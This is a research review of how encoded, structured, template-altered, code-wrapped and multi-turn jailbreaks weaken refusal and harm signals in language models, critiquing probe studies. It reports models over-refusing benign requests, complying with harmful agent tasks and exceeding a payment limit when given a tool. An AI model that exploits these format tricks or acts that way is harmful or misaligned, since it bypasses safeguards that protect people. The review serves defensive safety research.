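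Almost all of the improvement came from fewer refusals of benign requests, which fell from 45% to 16% in plain text and from 79% to 48% in the encoded version. The developers had added benign training examples to reduce over-refusal, and these evidently also helped with encoded requests, which look very different from plain text. Refusals of harmful encoded requests went from 99% to 94%, a change that could be due to chance. A benchmark with only harmful requests would not have shown the improvement.

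The shortfall stayed about the same as an absolute difference but shrank relative to the plain harm gap. The encoded gap was 36% of the plain one after the first stage (0.20/0.55) and 58% after the last (0.46/0.80), so by this measure the model became less sensitive to format. Zhang and colleagues emphasise the absolute difference, which supports their conclusion that post-training doesn't repair the problem. The ratio supports a more optimistic reading, and neither measure is obviously the right one. Both rest on one training recipe, and on one encoding because results for two others mostly failed the check for repeated text.

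### The withdrawn probe analysis

Llama's harm gap of zero has at least three possible explanations. The encoded format might make benign requests look harmful, so that every request gets a high harm score. The harm scores might still separate harmful requests from benign ones, while something else about the format triggers refusal. Or the harm signal might be too weak to separate them. Zhang and colleagues used a probe to try to distinguish between these explanations, then withdrew the result.

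A harm direction computed from activations on the plain requests separated harmful from benign encoded requests almost perfectly in all four models. This isn't strong evidence that the models represent harm the same way in both formats, because the encoded requests were versions of the same 200 requests used to compute the direction. If a model can read the encoding, its activations for an encoded request will be close to those for the plain version. The direction could therefore separate the encoded requests based on which request each one was, without any information about harm.

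This leak can be surprisingly large. Suppose the activations are pure noise in 4,096 independent dimensions, each with a spread of 1, and a researcher labels 100 prompts "harmful" and 100 "benign" at random. The average for the "harmful" group contains one hundredth of each member's own vector. A "harmful" prompt's projection onto the difference in means (before scaling) therefore includes about 4,096/100 ≈ 41 from its own vector, and a "benign" prompt's includes about −41. The other 199 prompts add random variation with a spread of about 9. Now suppose that each encoded prompt's vector has a cosine of only 0.3 with its plain version. The two groups of encoded prompts then average about +12 and −12, and

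AUROC ≈ Φ(24.6 / (9 × √2)) ≈ 0.97

although the labels mean nothing. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer dimensions, which makes the leak smaller, but it doesn't go away. When Zhang and colleagues compared requests that they had used to compute the direction with requests that they hadn't, using the same amount of training data, the first group scored 0.19 to 0.38 higher.

With separate requests for computing and testing the direction, the AUROC on encoded requests was between 0.618 and 0.811, always lower than the same model's AUROC on plain text. Some of the remaining signal may come from request length rather than harm, since length alone separates the two groups with an AUROC of 0.654. Zhang and colleagues say the lower scores point towards a weakened harm signal, but they don't claim this as a finding because they had only 100 requests of each kind and didn't intervene on the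 activations. It remains unknown whether the models fail to recognise harm in these encodings or recognise it and respond to the format instead.

A larger test could compute the direction from one set of requests and apply it to encoded versions of another, with the template around both. Measuring at both the last instruction token and the last prompt token would help distinguish the explanations. If Llama's benign requests scored high at the last instruction token, the format would be making them look harmful. If they scored high only at the last prompt token, Llama would probably be refusing in reaction to the format itself.

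### Ciphers that a model has learned to read

Few other studies have examined a model's activations on encoded requests. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, collected 25 types of jailbreak and measured how the most effective ones changed a model's harm signal, but they left out Base64 and ROT13. The signal usually fell, though the size of the drop was not proportional to how often a jailbreak worked.

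The best evidence comes from He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*. They trained probes to detect conversations that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and applied them to text in five ciphers. At first, Llama-3.1-8B couldn't read the ciphers, and the probes had an AUROC of about 0.60. After fine-tuning taught the model the ciphers, the same probes reached about 0.989 without retraining, compared with 0.999 on plain text.

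The first result is a control for the second. The encoded characters were the same before and after fine-tuning, so the probes can't have succeeded just because of how the text looked. The harm signal evidently appeared once the model could read the text, and it was similar enough to the plain-text signal for the old probes to detect it. This fits the idea that a probe may fail on encoded text only because the model reads that text poorly.

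But a cipher also preserves sentence structure, and Wang and colleagues found in *False Sense of Security* that probes can respond to structure instead of harm. A probe that responds to structure would transfer just as well once the model had learned the cipher. The fine-tuning may also have taught the model to convert encoded text into its existing representation of English. A model that learned an encoding in pretraining might represent it differently, so the result doesn't resolve the question about Llama and Cyrillic letters.

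*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) describes a probe on a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, including versions fine-tuned to answer harmful requests in cipher. The probe detected between 96.8% and 99.5% of harmful requests in three ciphers that weren't in its training data. A probe trained only on plain text did much worse, but adding a single family of ciphers to the training data improved it sharply.

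But the models that had learned ciphers received only harmful encoded requests in these tests. A probe that labelled all encoded text as harmful would have scored 100%, and adding ciphers to the training data could have taught it to do that. The same problem affects the study's claim that harm occupies many independent directions. Removing the first 100 directions the probe had used left it almost perfectly accurate, but encoded text probably differs from ordinary text in a great many ways, and any one of these differences would have been enough for the probe to score well.

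There is also indirect evidence that a model can convert a cipher into English internally. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model to write its reasoning in ROT13. They then used the logit lens, a method that converts the activations at an earlier layer into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. In the later middle layers, the most likely word was often the English version of the word the model was writing in cipher. The match was best around layer 58. A harm signal that depends on English meaning could plausibly work at such a layer whatever the characters look like. However, the test questions were about state capitals, and the model was writing the cipher rather than reading a request in it. The model was also fine-tuned on its own English reasoning converted directly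 into ROT13, which may have encouraged it to keep using English internally.

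## Requests written as JSON or YAML, and the chat template

Writing a request as JSON keeps the words in plain English and changes only their arrangement. Even a small model that can't read Base64 can usually read JSON, so if it refuses fewer harmful requests in JSON, it probably isn't because it misunderstood them.

*Multi-Axis Refusal Modulation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared harmful requests written in prose with the same words in five structured notations. Programs commonly store data and settings in JSON, YAML and TOML. S-expressions are the nested lists in brackets that make up programs in the language Lisp, and XML puts text between named tags, much as web pages do. Llama-3.1-8B refused substantially fewer requests in JSON, YAML, TOML and S-expressions than in prose, but not in XML. The preprint's abstract gives no refusal rates or sample sizes and mentions no benign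 requests, so it is evidence that the effect exists, but not of its size or of what happens to the harm gap.

The activations for the structured formats lay close together. The difference between the mean activations for configuration text and prose gives a format direction. Steering along this direction made the model refuse less, and the effect grew steadily with steering strength. The format direction was close to perpendicular to the standard refusal directions.

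### What orthogonality would mean

Let f be the format direction and r the refusal direction, each of length one. Steering with strength α changes the refusal score to

(x + αf) · r = x · r + α (f · r)

If the two directions are exactly perpendicular, f · r is zero and the score at that layer stays the same however large α is. The model still refuses less, so the format must reduce refusals in some way other than lowering this score. For example, it might raise the refusal threshold.

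Even if the format direction f and the refusal direction r are largely orthogonal, a change of format may still shift the refusal score substantially, because it can move the activations a long way. The shift equals the distance moved along f multiplied by the cosine between f and r. Suppose JSON moves the activations 40 units along f and the cosine is −0.1. The refusal score then falls by 4, which is most of the difference between harmful and benign requests if their scores are on average 6 apart.

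The equation also applies only to the layer where the steering takes place. Later layers could still lower the harm signal in response to the format, and detecting this would require measuring the score at those layers too. A direction perpendicular to one refusal direction could also affect another. Joad and colleagues found several refusal directions, and *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) treats the number needed to control refusal as an open question.

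Other evidence suggests that structure can lower the signal itself. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) reports that harmful requests scored lower on the refusal direction when the accompanying tool descriptions were schemas instead of ordinary text. *The Geometry of Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, a blog post from the security company Zenity Labs, describes a test of three open-source malicious-prompt detectors. Structured attacks that got past the detectors had activations close to those of benign prompts, and steering the attacks towards plain text made the detectors block them again.

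The blog post is weak evidence, partly because it gives no detection rates. The steering also moved the activations towards those of malicious plain text, so it may have added a signal of malice as well as removing the format. Steering benign JSON in the same way would have helped to distinguish these effects. If the products had then blocked the benign JSON too, we could have inferred little about format from the restored blocking.

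### The XML exception and the replications

A simple explanation for the lower refusal rates, suggested by Wei and colleagues' idea of mismatched generalisation, is that safety training consists almost entirely of prose. XML is a problem for this explanation because it is structured text too. The explanation could still be right if safety training included more XML, or text resembling it, than JSON or YAML. This is plausible because prompts often use tags to separate instructions from documents. But we would then need a separate prediction for each notation, and testing those predictions requires knowing what was in the training data. Tülu 3 would be a good model for this, since its developers published their data.

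XML may also keep a sentence whole between two tags, while the other notations split it into short fields. Or a model may treat configuration text as data to describe rather than a request to carry out. It's not clear that this would leave XML unaffected, though, because many programs keep their settings in XML files.

The preprint also reports the same experiments on Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3 Medium. Both models refused less often, but whether they complied or gave evasive answers instead depended on the model family. Fewer refusals therefore do not necessarily mean more harmful answers, and an evasive reply may mean that the model did not process the text as a request. Seeing the drop in three families strengthens the evidence that format affects refusal, but not that it has a common effect on safety.

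### Refusal that depends on the chat template

A JSON request typed into a chat window still reaches the model inside the chat template, which puts the same markers before and after the request in every conversation. Safety training could therefore teach a model to rely on those markers. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, looked for this reliance in six chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They paired harmful instructions with harmless ones of the same token length and studied the closing markers, since the opening ones come before the request and can't contain information about it.

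In their main experiment, Leong and colleagues intervened on attention heads, the units that make up each layer's attention part, while a model processed a harmful instruction. They replaced the information the heads took from one region of the prompt with what the heads would have taken from the harmless partner. Replacing the information from the closing markers moved the model strongly towards compliance, even when they changed only a few heads. In most of the models, the effect was much smaller when they did this for the user's own text.

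The models still use the user's text. The markers are identical for every request, so any information about harm at those positions must have come from the instruction in earlier layers. Replacing the instruction's activations for the last token alone doesn't remove this information, because the markers already contain it. The result fits the account of Zhao and colleagues, in which harmfulness can be read at the end of the instruction and refusal forms over the markers. A format could therefore weaken refusal by disrupting the transfer of information from the instruction to the markers, even if the model still recognizes the harm.

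Leong and colleagues also tracked a harm score at the closing markers of Llama-3-8B during attacks. In successful attacks, the score stayed low at every marker. In failed attacks, it started low at the later markers, then rose sharply in the middle layers. Like other scores read near the end of the prompt, this one may reflect the decision to refuse.

A direction computed at the markers also detected harm in the model's answers. Leong and colleagues used it to monitor each answer as the model wrote it, and steered the model towards refusal when the score was high. This reduced the success rate of PAIR, an attack in which another language model repeatedly rewrites a request, from 94.3% to 11.9% against Gemma-2-9B and from 56.6% to 16.2% against Llama-3-8B. These figures don't show how often the monitor would interrupt a harmless answer. Monitoring answers could be useful for unfamiliar request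 formats, because the model may well still answer in ordinary prose.

### Missing and altered markers

Zhao and colleagues had already weakened refusal by deleting the closing markers. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) removed different parts of the template from the prompts of three small chat models and tested the models on HarmBench (*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*). The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers before any further training.

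| Model | Full template | No start or end markers | No role markers | Request alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.2% | 16.4% | 22.3% | 35.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 11.6% | 15.7% | 17.8% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.7% | 32.4% | 48.8% | 32.1% |

Every change to the template made the models less safe, but refusal doesn't depend on any single marker. The effect was small in Gemma. Qwen was less safe with part of the template than with none of it, so an unfamiliar arrangement of markers may matter as much as a missing one.

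Budathoki and colleagues mainly studied distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. They trained the three models on harmless instructions, inside the chat template or as plain text. Training inside the template rotated the direction between harmful and harmless prompts, so that its cosine similarity with the original direction was only 0.53 to 0.75. After training on plain text, the similarity was 0.97 to 0.99. On SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, Gemma's rate of harmful answers rose from 16.0% to 51.4% after training inside the template and to 19.2% after training on plain text.

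Budathoki and colleagues suggest training on plain text and deploying in chat, but models trained this way were often less safe when tested without the chat template. Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench was 41.0% in that test, compared with 19.9% before training. Across the three models and two benchmarks, plain-text training reduced safety more without the template than with it in five of six comparisons. A test that used only the chat template would therefore miss some of the loss in safety.

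In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence that safety training makes models depend on the template. They tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, on three sets of harmful requests with and without the template. The table shows the average drop in the rate of safe responses, in percentage points, when they removed the template.

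| Model | Before their safety training | After fine-tuning on safe examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1.2 | 12.8 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | −1.3 | 7.6 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.8 | 15.8 | 13.5 |

Safety training opened a gap in the two DeepSeek models, which had almost none before. Qwen3-4B's gap was large from the start and barely changed. On StrongReject, a benchmark of harmful requests, fine-tuning raised the 7B model's rate of safe responses from 35.1% to 99.0% with the template and from 34.5% to 77.7% without it, so the improvement without the template was still about two thirds as large.

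Fine-tuning also made the 7B model refuse 48.7% of harmless requests on average, up from 1.7%. Some of the safety lost without the template may therefore have come from indiscriminate refusal, but Liu and colleagues compared results with and without the template only on harmful requests.

### When the answer must follow a format

A developer can also leave the request in prose and require the answer in JSON. Unlike a structured request, this may leave the model nowhere to put a refusal. Many systems enforce the format through constrained decoding, which gives zero probability to any token that would break it. Suppose a model gives 98% probability to "I", the start of "I can't help", and 1% to the opening bracket of a JSON record. If the bracket is the only token allowed, its probability becomes 100%, and the model produces the record however strongly its activations represent harm.

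The model can then refuse only inside the record, by writing a sentence declining to help in a free-text field. If every field accepts only fixed values such as "low", "medium" or "high", it can't refuse, so a refusal rate of zero provides no evidence about whether it recognized the request as harmful.

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) measured this effect with unanswerable questions instead of harmful ones. Each of 13 models had to describe the public reaction to a social media post without seeing any replies. GPT-5.5 invented a reaction once in 40 trials when it answered in prose, and never when each JSON field allowed "insufficient evidence" or an empty value. When the schema required an answer in every field, it invented a reaction in all 40 trials. The nine open models did so too, though most usually invented a reaction in prose as well.

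Claude Haiku 4.5 instead broke the format in all 40 trials and explained in prose why it couldn't fill in the fields. Constrained decoding would have prevented that. When Usman enforced the schema on five open models but let them decline within it, the models never did so for the reaction's sentiment, themes or example quote. So adding a field value for refusal may not be enough for weaker models. Usman's results concern honesty about missing evidence, and a model might decline more readily when a request is harmful.

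The closest test with harmful requests uses multiple-choice questions. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Choices Become Risks*, wrote 300 questions in which all four options were harmful, and gave them to 14 models in Chinese and English. When the models were asked to choose an option and explain it instead of answering an open question, GPT-4o's rate of unsafe answers in Chinese rose from 1.0% to 31.0% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 0% to 72.3%. GPT-5's rate reached only 1.7%. Answers that gave only a letter didn't count as unsafe. The average rate of answers with concrete, usable harmful content rose from 4.7% to 53.4%.

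The format put pressure on the models, but they could still have refused in prose. Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell from 78.0% to 6.0% when the prompt also asked for a concrete procedure, so the model could evidently refuse these questions in multiple-choice form, although asking for a procedure may itself have made the harm more obvious. Adding a refusal option or a safety instruction brought the rate close to zero in several of the stronger models. The answer options also add harmful text to the request, so the experiment changes more than the answer format.

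Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, tested how listing answer options and telling the model how to answer each affect refusal. They used WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. For questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually refused when they were open-ended, the probability that its answer began like a refusal was about 0.5 with the options present, and fell to about 0.05 when the prompt told the model to reply with only a letter. The required answer format therefore mattered much more than the list of options.

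Activations for these questions had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction when the questions were open-ended and about 0.04 when they were multiple-choice, close to the 0.03 for benign prompts. Epifantsev and colleagues argue that the model selects an answer letter before refusal can develop. When they disabled the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters, the probability of a refusal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads had little effect.

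That is a small recovery compared with the 0.5 seen without the instruction, and it didn't occur in Qwen3-8B. The low cosine also appears too early for their explanation. It appears at layer 11, but the model selects a letter at layers 15 to 18, so the choice of letter can't have caused it. The instruction more likely affects refusal earlier, by changing what the model is preparing to write. It's unknown whether the instruction also weakens recognition of harm, because Epifantsev and colleagues used a direction that contrasts refused with answered prompts and didn't measure a separate harm direction.

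## Code tasks and multi-turn conversations

A request in JSON still states what the user wants, but a code task may not. The harmful content then becomes readable only as the model completes the code. *DoubtProbe* describes a model that treated a harmful request wrapped in code as ordinary code completion and produced a program that set out the harmful steps. In a multi-turn conversation, each message may look harmless even though together they lead to a harmful answer. In both formats, a model could fail to detect the harm by the end of the prompt but detect it later, while writing its answer.

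A "code" request may ask for malicious software or use code to wrap a request that has nothing to do with programming. *Code as a Weapon* (2026) warns against a similar mixture in benchmarks, which combine requests to write malicious software with requests to explain harmful techniques in prose. A model may refuse these kinds of request through different mechanisms, so a result for one may not hold for another.

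### Three kinds of attack

In *HARC*, Chua and colleagues measured harm and refusal signals in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B before training the models to link them. Following Zhao and colleagues, they took a harm direction from the last instruction token and a refusal direction from the last prompt token. They computed both directions by contrasting 300 harmful requests from AdvBench with 300 harmless ones from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary chat conversations.

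They then computed two more directions from the model's answers, averaging the activations over the first 32 tokens. If m stands for such an average over many answers, the directions before scaling are

harm in the answer: m_harmful − m_benign

refusal in the answer: m_refused − m_harmful

The models normally refuse AdvBench requests, so Chua and colleagues ablated the prompt's refusal direction to get harmful answers. Because the second contrast compares two kinds of answer to harmful requests, the subject of the request should not dominate it.

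They applied these directions to three kinds of successful attack: persona prompts, in which the model is told to play a character without restrictions; rewritten requests, which a language model rephrases until one version works; and code-wrapped requests, which present the harmful task as a program to complete. The table summarises the scores for Llama at layer 27 of 32, where its harm and refusal directions are nearly perpendicular.

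| Request | Harm score, prompt | Refusal score, prompt | Harm score, answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | High | High | High |
| Persona | High | Low | High |
| Rewritten | Below benign | Raised | High |
| Code-wrapped | Near benign | Near benign | Moderate |

The results for persona prompts are consistent with a model recognising harm and complying anyway, but those for code-wrapped requests are not, because their harm score stayed near zero in the prompt at every layer. This is the strongest evidence so far that changing a request's format can remove the harm signal from the prompt. The same result appeared in Qwen, where code-wrapped requests overlapped with benign ones.

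The other two patterns are less certain. Chua and colleagues found moderate to high scores for harm and refusal for both persona prompts and rewritten requests at the layer they plotted for Qwen, but they also write that rewriting made the harm score negative in both models. In Llama, rewritten requests succeeded as attacks even though the refusal score was raised, so a raised score isn't always enough for a refusal, and not every successful attack suppresses the refusal direction.

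Code-wrapped requests drew more harmful answers from larger models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average harmfulness of the answers was 0.35 for Llama with 8 billion parameters and 0.69 with 70 billion. For Qwen, it was 0.42 with 7 billion and 0.63 with 72 billion. Wei and colleagues had warned of the same trend for encoded requests.

### Missing comparisons for code

AdvBench and UltraChat differ in style as well as harm, so a direction that contrasts them will partly represent style. A program resembles neither dataset, so its low score may be poor evidence about harm. The negative scores for rewritten requests also suggest that the direction partly represents style, since it would be strange for a model to represent a disguised harmful request as less harmful than an ordinary benign one. Chua and colleagues suggest that the rewrites resemble educational or safety-minded text, which is a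 similarity in wording.

The comparison also lacks benign code tasks. Chua and colleagues plotted harmful requests in code next to benign requests in chat, so any general effect of code on the harm score looks like an effect specific to harmful requests. If code lowers every score by the same amount, as JSON did in the invented example, the model may still distinguish harmful code tasks from benign ones. The last-token confound makes this problem worse, because a code task often ends in program text instead of a sentence.

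Plotting only successful attacks also lowers the average harm score if the model refuses the requests it recognises as harmful. For example, if code-wrapped requests have harm scores spread evenly from 0 to 10 and the model refuses everything above 5, the average is 5 for all requests but 2.5 for successful attacks. This can't be the whole explanation, because Chua and colleagues selected persona prompts in the same way and those kept a high harm score. But it does mean that the plots understate how much harm the models detect in code-wrapped requests overall.

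In the one independent study of activations on malicious programming requests, Chen, Wang and colleagues (*SpecCloak*, 2026) compared requests in ordinary prose with requests that read like engineering specifications, in five open models. They first used harmless programming tasks to find a direction that separates requests for code from requests for explanation or review. In every model, activations at the end of the prompt lay further towards the code end of this direction for the malicious specifications than for the prose versions. In a check on harmless tasks, an instruction to return only code moved activations strongly along this direction, while the layout of the request hardly moved them.

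This resembles what Epifantsev and colleagues found when they told a model to reply with a single letter. In both cases, the model may be less likely to refuse because of what it is preparing to write, regardless of how harmful it represents the request to be. Chen and colleagues didn't establish that the shift towards code causes the lower refusal rate. Role descriptions, length and technical detail changed along with the output requirement.

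The specifications also lay farther from the average benign request than matched prose requests did. In Qwen3-8B, the distance was 951 for specifications and 447 for prose. This is consistent with the finding that code-wrapped requests lie close to benign ones, because the distance includes differences along every direction in the residual stream, while a harm score measures only one direction. An activation can be 951 units from the benign average and have the same harm score as that average. The benign requests also described different tasks from the malicious ones, so the extra distance doesn't show that the models detected harm.

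### Harm signals in the answer

Persona prompts and rewritten requests both had strong harm scores in the answer, even though the rewritten requests had scored below benign ones in the prompt. Chua and colleagues conclude that a model can recognise harmful content while writing it, even after failing to recognise the request as harmful. The evidence is weaker for code-wrapped requests. They report moderate activation in both models, which their measurements support, but when discussing the limits of their method they call these attacks "fully benign" in both the prompt and the answer.

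A moderate score is hard to interpret here because the answer directions come from answers to ordinary chat requests. They may fit answers written as code poorly, so the score could understate what the model detects. The score could also be too high if code differs from chat along the same direction for reasons unrelated to harm. Scoring answers to benign tasks in the same wrapper would help settle which error is larger. Chua and colleagues also scored each type of answer at the token where its signal peaked, which shows that a signal appears at some point but not that it lasts throughout the answer.

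They also report strong refusal scores in the answers to persona prompts and rewritten requests, and infer that a refusal signal appears too late to change the model's response. But the two answer directions overlap, with a cosine at layer 27 of 0.27 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. Harmful content alone could therefore produce much of what looks like a late refusal signal, especially in Qwen.

Models' answers sometimes suggest that they recognize harmful content only after writing it. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) notes that models which have just written harmful content may add a safety disclaimer. This shows that the harmful text can influence what comes next, though a model might also have learned that warnings tend to follow certain kinds of text.

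It is less clear whether a harm signal in the answer is an assessment of the request or a description of the words already written. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) studied language models that refine all the positions of an answer together instead of writing from left to right, so a probe can read those positions before they hold any words. The probe's score mostly followed whether the request was harmful, regardless of what the model then did. Refusal also contributed, since a tenth of the benign requests that the model refused scored very high, above 0.917. In these models, at least, the signal doesn't depend on finished harmful text, but the same test can't be run on a model that writes one token at a time, because it has no answer positions to read before the words are written.

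In Qwen, the harm directions for prompts and answers had a cosine similarity of only 0.19 at layer 12 and 0.31 at layer 27. This complicates the claim that one direction represents harm everywhere. A monitor trained on prompts may therefore need separate training to detect harm in answers.

### Harm signals across turns

*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) tracks the harm signal through conversations with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Three automated frameworks generated the user's messages, and each attempt lasted up to ten turns. Crescendo starts with harmless questions and gradually escalates, ActorAttack approaches its goal through a network of fictional characters, and X-Teaming plans a strategy before carrying it out.

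The researchers gave the model each conversation in four forms: the full history, the latest message alone, the whole history merged into one user message, and the direct request after several harmless filler turns. At each stage, they read the model's internal representation at the last token of the latest user message and measured how well harm directions separated attacks from benign conversations.

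AUROC rose from early turns to late ones, most clearly for Crescendo and ActorAttack, and it was highest in the middle and late layers. The full history gave the best separation, and removing it or merging it into one message generally lowered the AUROC, so the signal doesn't come only from the latest message. Husieva and Alvarez conclude that these attacks don't succeed by hiding harm from the model.

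The rise could simply reflect differences in topic. Husieva and Alvarez computed the directions from harmful and benign goals on matching topics, but they did not match the topics of the 50 harmful and 50 benign goals in the test. The benign ones include asking where the Hollywood Walk of Fame is and how to remove rust from a bicycle. An attack moves closer to its real subject with each turn, while a conversation about rust stays on rust, so a direction that tracked only the topic would also separate the two groups better over time. Husieva and Alvarez suggest that the later messages state the harmful intent more openly.

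Benign conversations about sensitive subjects are a harder test. Kramár and colleagues' work on Gemini included some that discuss cybersecurity over several turns without becoming malicious. Their rolling probe, which missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks, flagged 11% of these benign conversations. Another probe, which used the highest value of a running average, missed only 5% of the attacks but flagged 75% of the benign conversations. Detecting a dangerous subject is evidently much easier than detecting that the user means harm.

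Husieva and Alvarez also compared the directions from the three frameworks. The cosine similarities were low to moderate, with Crescendo and ActorAttack the most alike and X-Teaming nearly perpendicular to both. Directions transferred between frameworks to some extent, but usually worked best on the framework they came from. Husieva and Alvarez infer that different attacks follow different directions within a broader harm subspace.

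Differences in writing style would produce the same pattern. Each direction contrasts one framework's attacks with benign dialogue, so it contains whatever is typical of that framework's messages. Suppose that every direction is the sum of a shared harm component of length 1 and a style component of length 2, and that the style components are perpendicular to harm and to each other. The cosine between any two directions is then

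1 / (1² + 2²) = 0.2

although the harm component is identical in all of them. The low cosines are therefore weak evidence that the model represents harm differently in each kind of attack.

The comparison with refusal is even weaker. Husieva and Alvarez's "refusal-related" direction contrasts successful attacks with failed ones, based on a judge's score for the last answer. But an attack can fail without a refusal if the answer is vague or off topic. The low cosine between this direction and the harm direction is therefore consistent with the model representing harm and refusal separately, but doesn't test this directly.

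### Answers that look benign

An earlier study, *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025), appears to have found the opposite. It examined five successful Crescendo conversations with Llama-3-8B and with a version fine-tuned using circuit breakers, a method that changes the activations for harmful content so that harmful answers break down. Crescendo still succeeded in 54% of automated attempts against the protected model, compared with 64% against the original. The developers of circuit breakers had reported an average success rate of 3.8% for single-message attacks.

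Bullwinkel and colleagues kept a conversation's final harmful answer fixed and varied how many earlier turns preceded it. They trained probes on answers to single requests, then measured the share of the final answer's tokens that the probes classed as harmful. The share tended to fall as they included more turns, usually with a sharp drop from one turn to two. When they replaced the history with the direct harmful request, the share rose considerably. Since the answer itself did not change, the probes' classifications depended on the text before it.

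This limits what we can conclude about whether models recognize harmful content as they generate it. Chua and colleagues found high harm scores in answers to persona prompts, which usually state the harmful request outright. In a Crescendo conversation, no one states the request outright, and a probe can then score the same kind of content as benign. Masking the model's own earlier answers raised the harmful share in some conversations and changed little in others, so the earlier answers sometimes contributed to the final one being scored as benign.

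The probes could have caused part of the decline. They had an accuracy of at least 0.997 on single requests, but they were not trained on longer conversations. The experiments in *False Sense of Security* suggested that probes of this kind may label any input unlike their training data as benign, and each added turn makes the input less like that data. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may be detecting some difference other than harmfulness. Testing the probes on a harmful answer to a direct request, placed after several turns of unrelated harmless conversation, would have shown how much the extra length alone matters.

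Both results can be true, partly because the two studies examined different tokens. Husieva and Alvarez looked at the end of the user's message, and Bullwinkel and colleagues looked at the model's answer. They also compared conversations against different baselines. A long history may lower every harm score, much as JSON did in the invented example. Probes trained on single requests would then label harmful answers in conversations as benign, while a comparison among conversations could still separate harmful from benign ones.

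The same possibility weakens the conclusion that multi-turn attacks don't hide harm. Husieva and Alvarez measured AUROC, which can rise over a conversation while the harm score stays too low to cause a refusal. To show that the model represented the harm as strongly as in a direct request, they would need to compare the scores themselves, along with the score at which the model starts to refuse.

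Merging the conversation history into one message made almost no difference to the answers that Bullwinkel and colleagues studied, but it generally lowered the AUROC in Husieva and Alvarez's study. The first result suggests that the markers between turns matter little once the model is answering. The second may mean that the signal at the end of the user's message is weaker without those markers, or that a direction found in ordinary conversations fits a merged message less well.

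### Drift in long conversations

A harm signal that builds up slowly has to compete with everything else that changes in a long conversation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, measured this in six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters that were using tools. (This is a third team, separate from the two Wang groups discussed earlier.) They recorded the activation after each new message or tool result, projected each change onto a harm direction u, and added up the results. The sum simplifies to

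(h₁ − h₀) · u + (h₂ − h₁) · u + … + (hₜ − hₜ₋₁) · u = (hₜ − h₀) · u

where h₀ is the activation after the system prompt and hₜ the current one. The total is how far the conversation has moved along u since it began.

Harmless steps also move it. If each ordinary step adds 0.5, a harmless run of 20 steps reaches 10. A five-step run in which an attack adds another 6 reaches only 8.5, so the harmless run looks more harmful. Wang and colleagues corrected for this by removing from u the average change in benign runs and the main directions along which benign changes vary.

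On ASEval, a benchmark that places harmful instructions inside otherwise harmless runs, the uncorrected direction had an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.71 across the six models, and the corrected direction had 0.90 to 0.98. From the uncorrected result alone, a researcher could have concluded that the models barely represent this kind of harm. On a second benchmark, where every turn advances the attack, both directions had an AUROC of at least 0.99.

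The corrected direction may still respond partly to the arrival of an unexpected instruction, whether or not it is harmful. The first component that Wang and colleagues removed tracked how far the run had progressed, the next ones separated tool results from user messages, and later ones distinguished one tool from another. In these agents, ordinary features of tool use had hidden most of the harm signal.

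## Tool schemas and the weakening of the refusal signal

A model can act on other software only through tools, which are functions that a developer provides and the model calls by writing a short structured message. The developer describes each tool in a schema, usually a JSON record with the tool's name, its purpose and the inputs it needs. Adding tools changes the text around a user's request, but the request itself can stay in ordinary English with the same wording, unlike a request typed as JSON.

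### Refusing in words and calling the tool

*Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) is an early measurement of the gap between chat and tool use. It used 100 harmful tasks, each with a chat version and a version for browser agents, which operate websites for a user. The chat version might ask for a scam email, and the browser version would ask the agent to send it. GPT-4o attempted 12% of the tasks in chat and 74% as a browser agent. After people reworded the tasks that the agent had refused, it attempted 98 of the 100. The gap was much smaller for some models, and agents built on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 attempted only 11% and 10% of the original tasks.

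Kumar and colleagues also tested two parts of the agent setting separately. Placing a web page of about 25,000 tokens before the chat request made Gemini 1.5 comply more often but had little effect on the other models. Giving the models dummy tools, such as one for sending email, left them about as likely to refuse as in chat. So neither long inputs nor tools alone seemed to be enough to weaken refusal across the models.

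The browser tasks were worded differently from the chat tasks, which could explain part of the gap. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) kept the prompt identical and changed only whether the model had a payment tool. The rules limited each transfer to $1,000. Llama-3.1-70B never gave advice that broke the rules when it lacked the tool, but when it had the tool, it exceeded the limit or tried to in 12% to 85% of runs, depending on how the request was framed. However, exceeding a transfer limit is less serious than most of the acts requested in safety benchmarks, and a model without the tool cannot do it.

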